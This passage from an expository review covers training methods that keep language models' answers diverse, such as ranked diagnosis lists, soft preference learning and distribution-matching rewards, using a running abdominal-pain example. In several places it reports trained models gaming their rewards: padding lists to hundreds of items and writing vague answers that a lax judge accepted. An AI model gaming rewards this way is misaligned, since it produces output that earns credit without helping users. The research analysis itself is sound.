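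Training with confidences made the stated probabilities more accurate on DDXPlus. The average gap between confidence and accuracy for the first diagnosis was 1 percentage point, compared with 16 for the multi-answer model trained without confidences. The method did much worse on trivia questions from which the researchers had removed key information. The model tended to give its three answers confidences that added up to 100%, although the right answer was among them less than 30% of the time. In the running case, such a model would leave no probability for "something else".

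Each model also gives a fixed number of diagnoses. Puri and colleagues trained separate models to give two, three, four or five, and the share that were correct fell from 78% with two to 62% with five. (The figure for three was 68% in this comparison, not 79%.) The number of correct diagnoses per list still rose, from about 1.6 to 3.1. A model that must always name three will include implausible diagnoses when only one is plausible, and will omit plausible ones when there are six.

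The DDXPlus reference lists are an imperfect guide to good advice. In one example, the patient has a fever, stabbing chest pain and shortness of breath, and is coughing up blood. The reference list includes acid reflux and stable angina but not pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung that a doctor would want to rule out. The trained model put pulmonary embolism first and received no credit for it. The scoring also requires an exact text match, so a correct diagnosis under another name counts as wrong.

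### Ranked lists and the problem of length

In *Single Answer Is Not Enough*, Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025) compared prompting, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as ways to get ranked lists of answers from medical models. They turned multiple-choice exam questions into open-ended ones and used a judge model to decide whether an answer matched the official one.

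Prompting for a list worked well for most of the models. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the official answer 49.2% of the time when asked for one answer, and included it 68.5% of the time when asked for a list, although its lists averaged only 3.4 items. Asking for a list didn't make its first answer less accurate. Each list was also scored 1/r, where r is the position of the official answer, and Gemini averaged 0.589. Since 68.5% of its lists contained the answer, it could reach that average only if the first item was right at least 49.2% of the time. So the loss of first-answer accuracy in the DDXPlus experiment may not occur in stronger models.

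The researchers trained four versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They fine-tuned one on lists written by a larger model, keeping only lists that contained the official answer. They trained the other three by reinforcement learning, each with a different reward. The first received a full point if the official answer appeared anywhere in its list. The second received 1/r, where r is the official answer's position in the list. The third also received 1/r, but a judge model decided whether an item matched the official answer, so that different wording could count.

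| Training | Answer in the list | Average of 1/r | Items per list | Accuracy when asked for one answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 0.33 | 2.4 | 43.2% |
| SFT on lists | 48.9% | 0.42 | 2.5 | 1.2% |
| Reward for any position | 56.6% | 0.40 | 5.9 | 19.0% |
| Reward of 1/r | 61.6% | 0.45 | 17.0 | 21.9% |
| Reward of 1/r with a judge | 60.9% | 0.49 | 4.5 | 30.4% |

Reinforcement learning produced better lists than SFT by most of these measures, but every version became worse at giving a single answer. The SFT version failed almost completely at this because it kept writing lists when the prompt asked for one answer. A developer who wants an assistant to list the possible diagnoses for abdominal pain but answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France would have to train it on both kinds of question.

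None of the rewards discouraged long lists. A correct answer in seventeenth place still earns 1/17 of a point, so adding an item never lowers the reward. When the researchers applied the first two rewards to other starting models, several of them wrote lists that averaged more than 700 items, often with repeats at the end. One was the small Qwen3-4B. After training with the reward for a correct answer in any position, it included the official answer 71.6% of the time, more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its lists were too long to be useful. AlphaMed, a medical model previously trained on multiple-choice questions with reinforcement learning, did not write such long lists, but m1, which had been trained on them with SFT, did.

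The rewards also did not depend on the quality of the alternatives. If the official answer is appendicitis, a list that continues with a kidney stone and diverticulitis earns the same reward as one that continues with migraine and a sprained ankle. The DDXPlus reward is better in this respect because it checks every diagnosis.

Taveekitworachai and colleagues checked one model's alternatives afterwards, using exam questions for which experts had marked all the valid answers. Of the model's 1,149 lists of answers, 233 contained the official answer, but 78 of those were for questions with only one valid answer. Of the other 155, 55 included every valid answer and 100 included only some. The check counted only exact matches, so it may have undercounted the valid answers.

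### Preference tuning with a separate control for variety

The list methods need reference answers. Soft preference learning, which Slocum and colleagues propose, works with ordinary preference data and changes preference tuning itself. The usual KL penalty does two jobs at once. It rewards the model for spreading its probability over many responses, and it penalizes responses that the starting model would find unlikely. Soft preference learning gives each job its own weight:

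average reward + α × entropy − β × cross-entropy

Entropy measures how spread out the model's responses are, and cross-entropy measures how unlikely they are under the starting model. When α equals β, this is ordinary RLHF. The best possible model gives each response a probability proportional to

π₀(y)^(β/α) × exp(r(y)/α)

so α, and no longer β, determines how far training magnifies a difference in reward. Suppose again that raters prefer one of two equally likely answers by 60% to 40%, and that β is 0.1. Ordinary tuning would give the preferred answer 98% of the probability. With α = 0.2, it would get 88%, and with α = 1, it would get 60%, the same as the raters' split.

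The method could also preserve hedged responses. In the earlier estimate, a slight preference for plain wording reduced their share from half of all responses to 14%. With α = 0.2, it would fall only to 29%.

Setting α to 1 has a serious drawback. With β = 0.1, the first factor in the formula raises the starting model's probabilities to the power 0.1, so a response that was ten billion times less likely than another becomes only ten times less likely, unless the reward also separates them. This removes much of what keeps the text fluent. Slocum and colleagues found that quality declined at high values of α and that values between β and 1 worked best.

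A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on HH-RLHF with soft preference learning offered a better trade-off between quality and diversity than one trained with DPO and sampled at a raised temperature. This held for all nine pairings of three quality measures with three diversity measures. In six of the nine, soft preference learning also beat sampling methods that discard unlikely tokens. In a separate experiment, it solved 10% more of the hardest school mathematics problems than DPO when each model had 128 attempts, but DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On multiple-choice questions, DPO made the model less well calibrated than the version it started from, while a moderately higher α made it better calibrated than that version without reducing accuracy.

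Soft preference learning keeps the answers in the same order as DPO. Its optimum is the DPO optimum with every response's probability raised to the power β/α, so an answer that raters wrongly pushed into second place stays there. It also acts on whole responses, so the kidney stone appears in more samples, but any one response may still leave it out.

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) introduces mode-conditioned training. The model receives each question six times, with instructions that begin "You are role 1", "You are role 2" and so on. A reward model scores the six responses for quality. Each response also earns a bonus for how much its meaning differs from that of the most similar of the other five, but only if its quality score passes a threshold based on the starting model's responses to the same question. Without this threshold, the model could earn the bonus by writing nonsense.

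The roles have no descriptions, so the model must learn how they should differ. If the instructions leave out the role, the model gives one ordinary answer. A developer could therefore request one answer to a factual question and six to an open one.

Mode-conditioned training raised the average distance between Qwen3-8B's responses to open-ended questions from 0.13 to 0.48 when the model wrote no reasoning. DivPO, a version of DPO that prefers rare responses of good quality, reached 0.27. Average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks also rose with mode-conditioned training, from 62.9% to 73.2%. Assigning the roles without training produced much less variety. On one task, proposing ideas for future scientific papers, mode-conditioned training barely increased variety and slightly lowered quality.

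The results with written reasoning look worse. The average distance rose to 0.91, which implies that responses to the same question had almost nothing in common. On one set of questions, the quality score fell from 4.90 to 3.39, probably because some responses no longer answered the question.

A person who asks for advice once sees only one role's answer, so a program would have to run all six roles and combine their answers. Each role is also rewarded more for differing from the others, even when there aren't six good answers. If only three diagnoses are plausible for the patient with abdominal pain, the quality threshold has to keep the other three roles from producing implausible ones. That threshold relies on a reward model, which may give higher scores to confident wording.

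### Rewarding correct answers that have become rare

Inverse probability scaling changes reinforcement learning, not preference tuning, for tasks in which an automatic check can accept more than one answer. Sinha and colleagues divide the reward for each answer by its frequency in a group of responses to the same question. Suppose a check accepts both appendicitis and a kidney stone, and 10 of 16 responses name appendicitis while 4 name the stone. Each appendicitis response receives a reward of 1/(10/16), or 1.6, and each stone response receives 4. The total reward for each diagnosis is 16, so the more common one no longer gains just by being common.

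In a simplified model without a KL penalty, training settles when each answer's probability is proportional to its reward. If the check accepts both diagnoses, the trained model names each one half the time, no matter how much more often it named appendicitis at the start.

If the check accepts only the patient's actual disease, naming appendicitis earns 0.5 on average over many patients with the same findings, a kidney stone 0.3 and the rest 0.2. A model trained this way should therefore give these answers 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, so its variety would reflect the real uncertainty. But any one response would be right only 38% of the time, compared with 50% for a model that always says appendicitis.

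Sinha and colleagues tested the method on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles in which several hypotheses fit the evidence and the full list of valid ones is known. The table shows the share of valid hypotheses that each trained model found.

| Puzzle | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causes and effects | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Three-dimensional structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
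| Logical rules for genetic traits | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These are the largest gains of any method described here, and as in diagnosis, several explanations fit the same evidence. But a computer can check whether a hypothesis fits a HypoSpace puzzle, which is rarely possible for a diagnosis. The method also needs a good estimate of how common each answer is. With only four responses per group, the model found 17.6% of the hypotheses in the first puzzle, hardly better than with ordinary training. In open-ended advice, software would also have to recognize when two differently worded responses give the same answer.

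### Training toward a chosen distribution

Some methods let developers decide in advance how common each kind of answer should be. In stance-distribution matching, Dierking and colleagues add a third term to the RLHF objective, which penalizes the model when its mix of perspectives differs from a target mix. If the new penalty has weight λ, the optimal share of each perspective is proportional to

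(share after ordinary RLHF)^(1 − w) × (target share)^w, with w = λ/(λ + β)

Ordinary tuning moves the two answers to 98% and 2%. If the developer wants 60% and 40%, setting λ equal to β gives about 90% and 10%, and setting λ to nine times β gives about 68% and 32%. Within each perspective, the model keeps the responses that ordinary RLHF would favour, so the developer can change how often a perspective appears without changing how well the model expresses it.

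Measuring the mix for every question would take too many responses, so Dierking and colleagues use one judge model to pick out the relevant questions and another to rate the position of each response, then combine the ratings across all those questions. This is reasonable for cultural values, where the overall balance may be what matters, but it would be unsafe for diagnosis. A model could match the target perfectly by diagnosing appendicitis in half of all patients with abdominal pain, even if those were the wrong patients.

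The evidence is also preliminary. In two experiments with a small Llama model, the researchers rewarded one side of a cultural value and set a target mix for another value. The model increasingly favoured the rewarded side, and its mix on the other value moved closer to the target. They did not test whether the method prevents the loss of steerability they found in their other experiments.

*MaD-RL* (Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues, 2026) combines a target distribution with a reward for correctness. In the simplest version, each response gets a bonus equal to its category's target share minus that category's actual share of the group of responses. If the target is 50% appendicitis, 30% kidney stone and 20% a third category, and 12 of 16 responses name appendicitis while 4 name a kidney stone, each appendicitis response loses 0.25 and each kidney stone response gains 0.05. Versions based on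 KL divergence and related measures came closer to uneven targets than this one.

No response in that group named a third possibility, so the bonus can't make it more common. In their experiments on mathematics and programming, Kulkarni and colleagues avoided this problem by first fine-tuning the model until it used all the categories. A developer who wants to preserve rival diagnoses would likewise have to act before they disappear, or restore them with examples before applying the bonus.

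The categories in those experiments were the languages in which the model wrote its solutions. In another experiment, they were equally correct answers to a simple request, such as naming one of the five oceans. None of the experiments involved competing explanations of the same evidence, so they don't show whether the method could preserve a differential diagnosis. Ordinary training can easily narrow a model even when there is no reason to prefer one option. In the language experiments, when the researchers rewarded only correct answers, a model that had used five languages about equally moved mainly to Chinese on one set of mathematics problems and to Spanish on another.

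Supervised fine-tuning can also reach a target level of variety, without any reward. Skobelev and colleagues found with survey answers that this can take thousands of examples, and that smaller sets sometimes make matters worse. Their analysis suggests that one reason is random error in training, which tends to make models less varied even when it doesn't favour any answer. Suppose the right split is 50/30/20, and training on a small sample gives 60/20/20 in one run and 40/40/20 in another. The average split is exactly right, but two answers from the same model match 44% of the time in the first case and 36% in the second, which averages 40% instead of the correct 38%.

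The researchers measured the human level using only combinations of question and demographic group that had at least 60 respondents. Few medical cases have independent diagnoses from 60 physicians. Even with such data, the model would learn how often physicians name each condition, which may differ from how often patients have it.

### What raters would have to record

Soft preference learning, mode-conditioned training and stance-distribution matching can all work with a reward based on human preferences, but none of them changes what raters judge. If raters prefer "appendicitis" to a careful differential, these methods can only limit the loss of alternatives. The list methods reward alternatives, but they depend on reference answers. To reward a good differential through preference tuning, developers would need raters to label more than which response is better.

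The label would have to treat each possibility separately. Suppose five physicians read the patient's findings before anyone knows the outcome and mark the conditions they would consider. All five mark appendicitis, four mark a kidney stone, two mark diverticulitis and none marks migraine. For each condition it names, a response could receive the share of physicians who marked it, minus a penalty of 0.2. "Appendicitis" alone would score 0.8. Adding the kidney stone would raise the score to 1.4, and then adding migraine would lower it to 1.2.

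This invented rule discourages padding and allows for disagreement among experts. It also works for questions that need only one answer. If every rater marks only Paris as the capital of France, a response that adds Lyon loses 0.2. Without such single-answer questions in the training data, preference tuning could turn a modest advantage for lists into a habit of always giving a list, as happened with SFT on lists.

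The rule still leaves out much of what makes a differential useful. Raters would also have to record how dangerous it would be to miss each condition, so that ectopic pregnancy could be included even when it is unlikely. They would also judge whether the stated probabilities are reasonable and whether the response names a test that could distinguish the conditions. Developers could combine these judgements into one score and use it to choose the preferred response in each DPO pair, or to train a reward model. Rating responses this way would take far more of a physician's time than choosing between two responses.

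Some existing scoring schemes include parts of such a label. The DDXPlus reward gives credit for each valid diagnosis but ignores danger and next steps. The physicians who compared o1-preview with doctors scored the differential as part of the reasoning and separately checked for diagnoses that must not be missed, but used these scores only for evaluation. The HealthBench criteria can penalize a differential that comes too early, as in the hand tremor example. None of the training experiments described here used preference labels that combine these elements.

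A detailed rubric would also need a careful judge. When Taveekitworachai and colleagues simplified the instructions for their judge model, the trained model learned to write vague or grouped answers that the judge accepted. Its average of 1/r on the final tests fell from 0.49 to 0.26. In the running case, "an abdominal infection or inflammation" might get credit for both appendicitis and diverticulitis, but the patient and doctor couldn't tell from it which test to do next.
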